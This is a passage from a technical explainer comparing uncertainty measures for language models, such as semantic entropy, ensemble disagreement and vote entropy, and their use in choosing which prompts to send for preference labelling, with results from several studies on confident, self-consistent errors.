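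Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives both responses 0.22. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes uncertainty has nothing to do with length, which is only sometimes true. In their experiments, dividing made a large difference on questions whose answers varied in length and none on questions with very short answers. Dividing also reduces the weight of the words that matter. If the policy gives "hot" and "cold" a probability of 0.5 each at one point in a 200-token response, that token adds only about 0.003 to the average.

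The cheapest version uses one response and takes its total −ln p(y | x) as the uncertainty. Researchers usually call this sequence probability.

### Average similarity between pairs

Another way to avoid strict groups is to score how similar each pair of responses is and average the scores:

average similarity = (2 / (N(N − 1))) Σ sim(y_i, y_j), summed over all pairs i < j

The eight wine-stain responses form 28 pairs. If a pair scores 1 when both responses recommend the same remedy and 0 otherwise, 11 pairs score 1 and the average is 0.39. Real similarity scores fall between 0 and 1, so a response that adds a drying tip can count as nearly the same as one without it.

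*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compares responses using two kinds of score. For the first, an embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how close the responses are. The second is an entailment classifier's probability that one response follows from the other. Embeddings can miss contradictions. As advice for a wine stain, "Rinse it in hot water" and "Rinse it in cold water" will probably score as close because they share almost every word, but heat can set the stain.

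Comparisons often include two variants, Deg and EigV. Deg is essentially one minus the average similarity between responses. EigV treats the responses as points in a network whose links are the similarities, and computes Σ max(0, 1 − λ_i), where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian matrix. The result is a count of meanings that can take fractional values. It equals 3 if the responses fall into three perfectly separate groups, and can fall between whole numbers if the groups overlap.

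### Comparisons on the same questions

Most comparisons of these measures test how well they detect wrong answers. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 measures on five models. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). When the models answered without reasoning first, Deg and EigV ranked best overall on the four smaller models. The individual results are much less tidy, as this selection of AUROC scores shows:

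| Task and model | Deg | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, Qwen3 (4B) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mathematics with reasoning, Qwen3 (1.7B) | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Programming, Qwen3 (4B) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

On trivia, changing the model reverses the ranking of the measures. On programming, all three measures are no better than guessing, perhaps because two programs that do the same thing can look quite different. Ou and colleagues also found that larger models get lower uncertainty scores on every measure, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit a larger one.

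The same model can give opposite results even on the same kind of question. Hobelsberger and colleagues also ran Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters on TriviaQA, where sequence probability did better, scoring 0.84 against 0.79 for average similarity. This may be partly because the two measures were tested on different answers. Those scored by sequence probability were right 61% of the time, and those scored by average similarity 51%.

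Nan and colleagues used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters to compare agreement among sampled answers with perplexity, a length-adjusted version of sequence probability, and with the model's own stated confidence. Agreement had the highest AUROC on both kinds of question. On mathematics it scored 0.89, compared with 0.69 for perplexity and 0.64 for stated confidence. On factual questions from web searches it scored 0.75, compared with 0.52 for perplexity and 0.61 for stated confidence.

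Counting the distinct meanings among sampled answers predicts errors surprisingly well. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per trivia question and found an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The count scored 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, EigV and their own estimate of the number of meanings both ranked above semantic entropy.

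I would try a measure on the prompts and model in question before choosing it based on these results, because changing the task or the model often matters more than changing the measure. Every question in these tests also had a known answer, and the scores reflect how well a measure finds mistakes. An acquisition rule needs to predict whether a preference label would improve the policy, which these results don't test.

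*Correction: the paragraph above should begin: "These results are a poor basis for picking a measure without trying it on the prompts and model in question, because changing the task or the model often matters more than changing the measure."*

### Disagreement between policies

All the measures so far describe one policy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that a single model's semantic entropy is formally the aleatoric part of its uncertainty, since it takes the model as given. Estimating the epistemic part requires other models that are also consistent with the training data.

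Suppose a second policy answers the wine-stain question with two responses for cold water, five for salt and one for hydrogen peroxide. Its agreement share is 0.625 and its entropy is 0.90, exactly as for the first policy, yet the two usually recommend different things. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures that difference:

JS = H(average of the two distributions) − average of the two entropies

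The averaged shares are 0.4375, 0.4375 and 0.125, with an entropy of 0.98, so the divergence is 0.08. It would be 0 if both policies gave each remedy at the same rate, and ln 2, or 0.69, if they had no remedies in common. This divergence is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of policy. The KL divergence can also measure disagreement, but it becomes infinite if one policy gives an answer that the other never does, which happens easily with eight samples.

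With more than two policies, a simple choice is the variance of the probabilities they assign. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, used it to train policies that copy an expert's recorded actions in video games and control tasks. Copying works badly once a small mistake takes the policy somewhere the expert never went, because it has no example to follow there and its mistakes pile up. Their method first trains an ensemble of E policies, each on its own random resample of the recordings. For an action a in situation s, the disagreement is

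C(s, a) = (1/E) Σ (π_i(a | s) − π̄(a | s))²

where π̄ is the ensemble's average. In a familiar situation, five policies might give an action probabilities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.93, for a variance of 0.0002. In an unfamiliar one they might give 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, for a variance of 0.08.

A separate policy then learns to copy the expert while reinforcement learning steers it away from disagreement. The raw variance worked less well than a simple penalty of +1 when the variance exceeds a threshold taken from the expert's recordings, and −1 otherwise. On six Atari games, this beat plain copying in most cases, often by a wide margin. An acquisition rule would use the same signal to send unfamiliar situations to people instead of avoiding them.

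Brantley and colleagues proved that the gap between their method's performance and the expert's grows in proportion to κT, where T is the length of the task, while for plain copying it can grow with T². The factor κ is small when the expert's recordings cover the situations a policy is likely to reach and the ensemble disagrees everywhere else. If the ensemble's members agree in some situation that the recordings don't cover, as they do when they share an error, κ can become infinite and the guarantee is lost.

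The variance formula doesn't work directly on whole responses. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the variance between policies will be practically zero regardless of which responses each policy is likely to produce. Comparing the policies' probabilities for the next token, or the share of each policy's responses with each meaning, avoids this problem.

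### Votes in a reward ensemble

The last measure asks which response the reward models like best. Singhal and colleagues give each of K reward models one vote, for the response it scores highest, and compute

vote entropy = −Σ (V_j / K) ln(V_j / K)

where V_j is the number of votes for response j. With five reward models, a unanimous vote gives 0, a 4-1 split gives 0.50 and a 3-2 split gives 0.67. Only seven values are possible, so many prompts will tie.

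Suppose all five reward models vote for the hydrogen peroxide response. The eight responses still have a cluster entropy of 0.90, so a rule based on sample disagreement may well select the prompt for labeling. A rule based on vote entropy will skip it, because the reward models all voted for the same response. Now suppose all eight responses recommend cold water and detergent, but three reward models vote for a one-line version and two vote for a version that explains why the method works. The cluster entropy is 0 and the vote entropy is 0.67, so the rule based on sample disagreement will skip the prompt and the rule based on vote entropy may well select it.

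The reward models' votes seem more relevant to deciding where preference labels are needed, since they concern which response is better. But a unanimous vote can be wrong. For example, hydrogen peroxide can bleach coloured cotton, and if none of the earlier labels involved ruined shirts, all five models may fail to account for this.

Vote entropy has two other weaknesses. It treats every response as distinct, so two nearly identical responses can split the vote. It also ignores the margin between scores. When every model gives two responses almost the same score, tiny differences decide the votes, and a 3-2 split may only mean that the responses are about equally good.

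Singhal and colleagues filter out pairs for which the models' predictions are mostly near 50%. They calculate the entropy of each model's predicted preference probability p, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), average it over the ensemble, and discard pairs whose average exceeds 0.6. A single model's entropy exceeds 0.6 when p is between 29% and 71%. In the earlier example of five reward models, the filter drops the pair when all five predict 50%, because the average entropy is 0.69, and keeps it when their predictions range from 95% to 5%, because the average is 0.35. The filter improved results only slightly in their experiments.

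### What the measures cost

For measures that use one policy, generating the responses usually takes most of the compute. Grouping them adds little because the entailment classifier is small. Kuhn and colleagues note that one comparison takes much less time than generating a single token with the main model. Eight responses need at most 28 comparisons, each run in both directions. They often need far fewer, because each new response only has to be compared with one member of each existing group. For the wine-stain responses, nine comparisons are enough if the five cold-water responses come first, followed by the two for salt and the one for peroxide.

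| Measure | Responses per prompt | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Predictive entropy | Several | Token probabilities |
| Agreement share | Several | Nothing for short answers, a way to group free text |
| Semantic entropy | Several | An entailment classifier, and token probabilities unless it uses counts |
| Average similarity | Several | An embedding model or an entailment classifier |
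| Divergence between policies | Several from each policy | At least two trained policies |
| Vote entropy | Several | A reward ensemble, retrained as labels arrive |

Ensembles require more resources because someone has to train them. Five separate reward models also need 40 scoring passes for eight responses, while five output heads on one shared model need only eight passes through the shared part. However, models that share most of their parameters are more likely to make the same errors.

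Every disagreement measure requires a project to sample several responses to each prompt it considers, including prompts that people never label. If only one prompt in ten goes to a person and each prompt gets eight responses, every preference label requires 80 generated responses. Generating them often still costs less than paying a person for a few minutes of work, but the difference shrinks as responses get longer and models get larger.

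## Testing whether agreement means that the model knows

If a policy gives the same answer in all twenty samples, training may have taught it the right answer or a mistake. Any measure that uses only those samples scores both cases the same. Information theory explains why. Tests on questions with known answers show how often the agreed answer is wrong.

### What samples from one model can measure

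Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. Write p(y | x, θ) for the probability that the model with parameters θ gives answer y to prompt x. If we average these predictions over the models, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which grows as the models' predictions become more different. For two equally weighted policies, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the wine-stain example. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which the expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty.

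Take two models and a yes/no question whose correct answer is "no":

| Model 1's chance of "yes" | Model 2's chance of "yes" | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is the same whether both models divide their probability evenly between two answers or each puts all its probability on a different one. Splitting the total separates these cases, because it is all expected entropy in the first case and all mutual information in the second. When both models put all their probability on the same answer, all three quantities are zero, whether that answer is right or wrong.

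Samples from one model estimate only that model's own entropy. A deployed language model has a single set of parameters, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that treating it as the only plausible model sets the mutual information to zero. All the uncertainty then counts as noise, even if it comes from missing knowledge. Where the two models contradict each other, twenty samples from Model 2 would all be "yes", with no sign that Model 1 disagrees. Drawing 200 samples would only estimate Model 2's entropy more precisely.

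Mutual information measures how much models differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the gap between a model's predictions and the true distribution. If the right answer is certainly "no" and a model gives "no" a probability of 1%, the gap is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. If two models both give "no" a probability of 1%, their mutual information is 0, but each has a gap of 4.6 nats. The gap is much closer to what people mean by not knowing, but calculating it exactly requires the true answers, which the labels are supposed to supply.

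The meaning of the two terms also depends on what we average over. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that averages over clarifications of the question instead of models. Suppose someone asks when the war ended. One clarification leads the model to answer 1918 every time, and another leads it to answer 1945 every time. The mutual information is again 0.69, but now it comes from the unclear question, and the expected entropy represents missing knowledge. The remedy here is to ask the user which war they meant.

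Nan and colleagues tried to determine from the responses alone whether disagreement came from an unclear question or from missing knowledge. They gave ten responses to a second model and asked it to explain the disagreement. In one case, the responses split evenly over whether a torch turns electrical or chemical energy into light, and the second model identified the cause, which was that some responses didn't account for the battery storing chemical energy. Disagreement fell a lot when the researchers clarified the questions diagnosed as ambiguous, but hardly changed where the diagnosis was missing knowledge. This method could keep a project from collecting labels for badly worded prompts, but it only examines responses that disagree, so it misses any mistake that every sample repeats.

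### Two teachers who are both right

Disagreement can also persist after a model has learned everything there is to learn. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2020) describes a learner that copies two teachers. In one situation, the teachers recommend different actions that work equally well. A learner that imitates both faithfully will choose each action half the time, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If it asks for help whenever the entropy exceeds, say, 0.3, it will ask every time it meets this situation, because the teachers' answers won't change how often it chooses each action.

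Nguyen and Daumé apply the same decomposition to the teachers. The expected entropy measures how inconsistent each teacher is, which is zero here, and the mutual information between the action and the teacher's identity is 0.69. This time the mutual information measures a difference in taste, which more questions can't remove. Uncertainty about the learner's own parameters shrinks with more data, so it would be a better reason to ask. Estimating it requires averaging over many possible learners and, for each learner, many possible teachers. Nguyen and Daumé found that with too few samples, the estimate can rise during training when it should fall.

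One method lets the learner ask a question only when it predicts that it won't make enough progress on its own. On two navigation tasks, this cut the number of questions substantially without making the learner worse at reaching its goal. The method worked because a program could measure the distance to the goal.

Preference labelling has no such distance, and labellers with different tastes take the place of the two teachers. A policy that learns from people who like short answers and people who like long ones may keep producing both kinds. If it does, a rule based on sample disagreement will keep sending the prompt to labellers. A rule based on a reward ensemble can avoid this, at least in principle, because it will stop requesting labels once all the members predict that people are about equally likely to prefer either response.

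### How often the agreed answer is wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples for each question they tried. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

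For each set of 50 samples, Ding compared the agreement share with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation between them would be zero if agreement were unrelated to correctness. It was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. The correlations were mostly higher on AIME, probably because wrong answers there can be spread over hundreds of numbers, while each GPQA question has only three wrong options.

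The GPQA results show how little high agreement can mean:

| Model | Majority answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning in writing first | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement but was no more accurate than mini. It was wrong on 52% of all entries and 48% of those with high agreement, so its high-agreement answers were only slightly more likely to be right than its answers overall. These figures also imply that 71% of its wrong answers were on high-agreement entries. People who checked only the remaining entries would have missed all of these errors.

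The same rule would work considerably better with mini when it reasons in writing first. By the same arithmetic, about 39% of its wrong answers had high agreement. People checking only the low-agreement entries would find that 62% were wrong, compared with 42% if they checked at random. Whether agreement is a useful guide therefore depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and a project needs some labelled examples to find out.

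Many of the confident errors recurred across different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried it. Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was still the same option text for only 56% of them, and it chose the option in position D about 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect. Some questions also appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which makes the model look worse than it is.

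Ding later ran a smaller check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions and ten samples for each. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, with 20% of its high-agreement answers wrong and a correlation of 0.74. Opus was right on 58% of the questions and Sonnet on 63%, a gap of only two or three questions. Frontier models usually score far higher than this on GPQA, so the set-up may have lowered both scores. The check suggests that models newer than GPT-4.1 still make confident errors, but it doesn't show how common those errors are in ordinary use.

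Other signals that take little compute are usually no better than agreement at identifying correct answers. Nan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement separated right from wrong answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for its stated confidence. The gap was smaller on factual questions, where the scores were 0.69 and 0.64. Ding also found agreement slightly ahead of two alternatives on 50 GPQA questions, though the margins of error overlapped heavily.

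Agreement was more useful for saving computation. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed, which used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. A project that samples several responses to every prompt could do the same to measure disagreement with less computation.

### Errors that more samples do not remove

Drawing more samples helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and a second wrong answer 20% of the time. The most common answer among 64 samples is then right only about 3% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample.

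In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per GPQA question from two small models. Taking a majority vote instead of a single answer lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose a little because it rose a lot on some questions. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, no better than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Llama's accuracy was close to chance on the whole test, so Qwen's results are the stronger evidence. Bahuguna found no mechanism that explained why agreement was an unreliable sign of a correct answer.

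Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer part of an explanation in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They looked at the cases in Ding's published GPT-4.1 runs where the majority was wrong. For each case, they used other runs on the same question to estimate how common each wrong answer was. Then they simulated independent votes using those estimates and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement.

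The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues repeated the test on five open-weight models with one fixed prompt, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement. A stable preference for one wrong answer to each question is therefore enough to explain most wrong agreement. If a policy gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, about 90% of its samples will agree on that answer, however many we draw. The unexplained agreement on AIME may come from the different prompts that the participants wrote. It is still unknown where the preferences come from, and the researchers conclude that agreement is "graded evidence, not certification".

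Some of these preferences probably come from post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, using 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the answer's average token probability was at least 95%. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. Part of the increase came from prompt format, but with identical prompts the post-trained versions of three models still made 4 to 14 times as many.

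When Huang and colleagues resampled the trained models' confident errors ten times, the models gave the same invented answer every time in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers fairly well before preference training, with an AUROC of 0.78, but afterwards its AUROC was 0.51, which is close to chance. This fits the loss of variety that preference training causes. It also suggests that a project looking for gaps in knowledge might learn more by sampling the model from before this training, even though those responses are less like what the policy now writes. Another option is to change the training. A version of DPO that limits how far the model can widen the gap between a preferred and a rejected response reduced confident errors by up to 35% in one of the models.

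A rule based on sample disagreement may catch a smaller share of mistakes as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if fifteen samples and the model's single most likely response all gave the same wrong answer. They tested Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

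Tan and colleagues also report that semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 or more on other errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is zero when every sample agrees, and no right answer can have lower entropy. Methods that don't rely on agreement also got worse, which is more informative. In one test with Llama 3.1 (8B), a small classifier that uses the model's internal representation of an answer had an AUROC of 0.92 on ordinary errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones.

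A stricter test is to reword the question instead of repeating it. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) did this with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial exam questions and calculations. Each question was altered in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing, translating or shuffling the options, with three variants of each type. The consistency of the answers was then scored from 0 to 1.

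| Consistency | Items | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

The model was highly consistent on 60% of its errors, and in 78% of those it gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Raising the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1 only reduced the share of all items that were consistent and wrong from 7.2% to 5.1%.

The same table also contains the best argument for using disagreement. People who checked only the low-consistency items, about 10% of the total, would find 40% of the errors, four times as many as if they checked the same number at random. Disagreement can therefore be a good guide to where errors are even when agreement is a poor guarantee that an answer is right. But a project that treats the other 90% of items as correct will miss the other 60% of the errors. How many of those items to label depends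 on the label budget.

Samples can also agree because they were all generated from the same false information. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), a system answered financial questions using documents it had retrieved. Average agreement among five samples was 0.55 when the documents were correct and 0.59 when the researchers put wrong figures into them, although accuracy fell to zero. Checking the answers against the same documents still left 65% of them wrong and unflagged, while checking against an independent source reduced this to 23%. Many preference prompts include a document to summarise or discuss, so the same problem can occur with them.

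### Asking a different model

The mutual information that one model's samples leave out can be estimated by bringing in other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, did this using only the text of the responses:

cross-model uncertainty = average similarity among a model's own responses − average similarity between its responses and those of other models

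If a policy answers "Zuma" every time and every other model answers "Ramaphosa", the first average is 1 and the second is close to 0. The score is then near 1, even though the policy's samples all agree. Adding this score to the policy's own disagreement gives a total.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the total on ten tasks with five models of seven to nine billion parameters, each from a different company. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten responses for each measure, with two from each of the five models for the total and all ten from a single model for its own disagreement. The total had a higher average AUROC than the model's own disagreement on every task. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Cross-model uncertainty was most useful when the model's own samples agreed. Among the 5% of responses with the most agreement, cross-model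 uncertainty was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The practical benefit was smaller. If the models declined to answer the most uncertain fifth of those multi-document questions, they got 69.2% of the rest right when the total was used to measure uncertainty and 66.2% when their own disagreement was used. On a test of obscure facts, the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

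Tan and colleagues found more encouraging evidence for using a second model. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also trained a classifier on a second model's internal representation of the first model's answers. For detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding a three-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836, while adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. Size mattered more than family in these tests, but a company training its strongest model has no larger model to use as the second one.

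### Errors that different models share

A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

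Test writers try to make some wrong options tempting, which can lead models to share more errors than they would by picking at random. But models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors than other models did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern holds, comparing models' answers will become less useful as models improve.

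Ding compared the Claude models with GPT-4.1 on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong, about twice the rate expected from how often each model chooses each answer letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 12, which could be chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, including at least one where they all chose the same option.

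In the financial tests, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave consistent wrong answers on 159 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Some excess is inevitable because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Counting inconsistent errors as well, both models were wrong on 282 items. The figures that Zhang, Gondara and Novikova give imply that each model was wrong on very roughly 440 items, so when one was wrong, the other was also wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

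Differences between the tests explain much of the gap between this result and the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. They compared a mid-sized model with a much larger one, which probably knew many of the answers that the smaller model got wrong, while the financial tests compared two frontier models of similar ability. Tan and colleagues also asked for free text and counted an overlap only when both models made the same error. The low figure may be realistic for a project with a small policy and access to a strong outside model, but I would expect an overlap closer to two-thirds for a frontier policy.

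*Correction: the last sentence should read: "For a frontier policy, something closer to two-thirds is more likely."*

Shared errors are a bigger problem for voting than for deciding which questions need a person. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. However, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the vote got wrong. The models therefore disagreed on most of the questions the vote got wrong, and that disagreement could have flagged them for a person.

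A project can use disagreement between models to decide which questions to send to a person, without knowing which model is right. Sending every question on which any of the 15 models differed would have caught nearly all of the vote's mistakes. It would also have sent questions that the majority got right, because among 15 models there is often a weak one that disagrees.

Agreement within a reward ensemble is probably less reliable than agreement among these models, because the ensemble's members often share both a language model and the labels they learn from. Building reward models from different companies' language models would help somewhat, but they would still share the labels. If labellers all prefer confident answers to correct ones, every reward model trained on their labels can learn that preference, and the ensemble will then agree on confident answers that are wrong.

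### Prompts without a correct answer

All of these tests score responses against known answers. Preference training also covers requests for advice, summaries, stories and explanations, where several different responses can be good, so results from questions with one right answer may not apply to these requests.

Hamidieh and colleagues included one task of this kind, writing one-sentence summaries of news articles, and comparing models worked worst there. A language model judged whether each summary was correct. Of the 80% of summaries with the lowest cross-model uncertainty, 22.0% were correct. Choosing the 80% by the model's own disagreement instead gave 26.5%, and combining the two measures gave 27.3%. Many different summaries were acceptable, so the models' summaries often differed without either being wrong. Across the tasks, cross-model uncertainty predicted errors best where the models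 tended to get the same questions right.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes two ways these measures fail on open questions. If a question has several valid answers, the correct responses vary and look as uncertain as wrong ones. If a question is ambiguous, the model may answer the same reading the same way every time, so agreement is high even though the user meant something else. A rule based on sample disagreement would send the first question to people and skip the second. For preference labels, this is often the opposite of what is needed, as with the poem about rain and the question about leaving a job.

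People often disagree about such responses too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts and collected 25 human ratings per response, 18,750 in all. It also had people compare pairs of responses, and for some pairs their choices were split almost evenly among all the options. The paper found that language models tend to give similar responses to open-ended prompts. Models' responses can therefore agree even when people disagree about whether they like them.

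One person's preferences can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If each person has a fixed preference and every label has the same independent chance of departing from it, a 68% match means that one label in five is wrong. A reward model that always predicted the fixed preference would then match only 80% of the labels. The sample is small, but it shows why a policy whose responses agree 95% of the time could not predict people's choices 95% of the time.

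People may also lack fixed preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels record a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the question was asked, and some a choice by a person who had no preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related problem that when several responses are acceptable, it isn't clear what pooled labels measure. In either case, a model could predict the labels well without learning anything people care about.

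We can define "knowing" here as predicting the distribution of people's preferences instead of a single right choice. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automated raters to predict how human judgements will divide. By this standard, a reward model knows people's preferences between two poems if it predicts that 60% will choose the first and about 60% do. To test whether agreement indicates knowledge, we could check whether these predictions are more accurate on prompts where the sampled responses agree.

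None of the studies above reports that test, so there is much less evidence that agreement predicts people's preferences than that it predicts correct answers. The test would need many labels. Even with 25 people judging each pair, a 50% share has a standard error of ten percentage points, so detecting small differences in accuracy would take hundreds of pairs.

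## Choosing which prompts to label, and whether this beats choosing at random

A project with 100,000 prompts and a budget of 5,000 labels can label only 5% of its prompts. It can rank them with an acquisition rule and label the top 5,000, or it can draw 5,000 at random. A random draw requires no scoring and contains the common kinds of prompt in about the same proportions as the full set, so it is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Papers that propose a rule usually report that it beats random choice, but a 2026 comparison on newer models found that one of the best-known rules mostly did not beat it.

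### Counting different answers

The simplest rule comes from a related task. Language models often answer better when the prompt starts with a few worked examples, which people have to write. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, used disagreement to decide which questions people should work through. Their method, Active Prompting, samples ten answers to each of up to 1,000 questions and computes

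disagreement = number of distinct answers / number of samples

A person then writes out solutions to the top four to eight questions, and the model sees those solutions before every test question.

The eight wine-stain responses contain three different remedies, so they score 3/8 under this formula. The score ignores how often each answer occurs, so a 9-1 split on a yes/no question gets the same score as a 5-5 split. Diao and colleagues therefore took the frequencies into account for yes/no questions.

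As a control, the same person worked through the same number of questions chosen at random. With code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, accuracy on school mathematics was 78.6% with random questions, 82.2% with questions chosen by the number of distinct answers, and 83.4% with questions chosen by entropy. The averages over eight tests were closer together, at 79.4%, 80.9% and 81.6%. Accuracy also depended on who wrote the solutions. When Diao and colleagues replaced their own solutions with those from the dataset, the 82.2% rose to 84.0%. That gain is half as large as the gain from choosing questions by the number of distinct answers instead of at random.

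These results don't carry over easily to preference labels. A worked example contains the right answer, so it can help whenever the model would have got the question wrong, and disagreement predicts those errors fairly well. But a preference label cannot supply an answer that the policy never produced. Disagreement also doesn't always mean that a label is needed, since a policy can write many different poems in response to the same request even if it already handles that request well.

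### Entropy first, then a gap in reward

Muldrew and colleagues built a rule for preference labels from two rankings. For one of their tasks, summarising posts from the website Reddit, a round goes as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and estimate the policy's predictive entropy on each from eight responses.
2. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy and generate two responses to each.
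3. Rank these pairs by the absolute difference between their two implicit rewards, and have the labeller compare the top 128.
4. Retrain the policy from its starting point on all the labels so far, then repeat.

If every prompt in the first step gets its eight responses, the policy writes 512 responses for each label bought.

The third step relies on DPO giving the most weight to pairs that the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order. A large reward gap means that the policy is confident, and early in training it is often wrong. In the first round, the policy is still identical to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the ranking is arbitrary. As expected, all the rules did about equally well with the first 128 labels.

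The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Both models had about 800 million parameters, and each figure below is an average of nine runs. The comparisons were against the starting model's continuations for film reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy only | Reward gap only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
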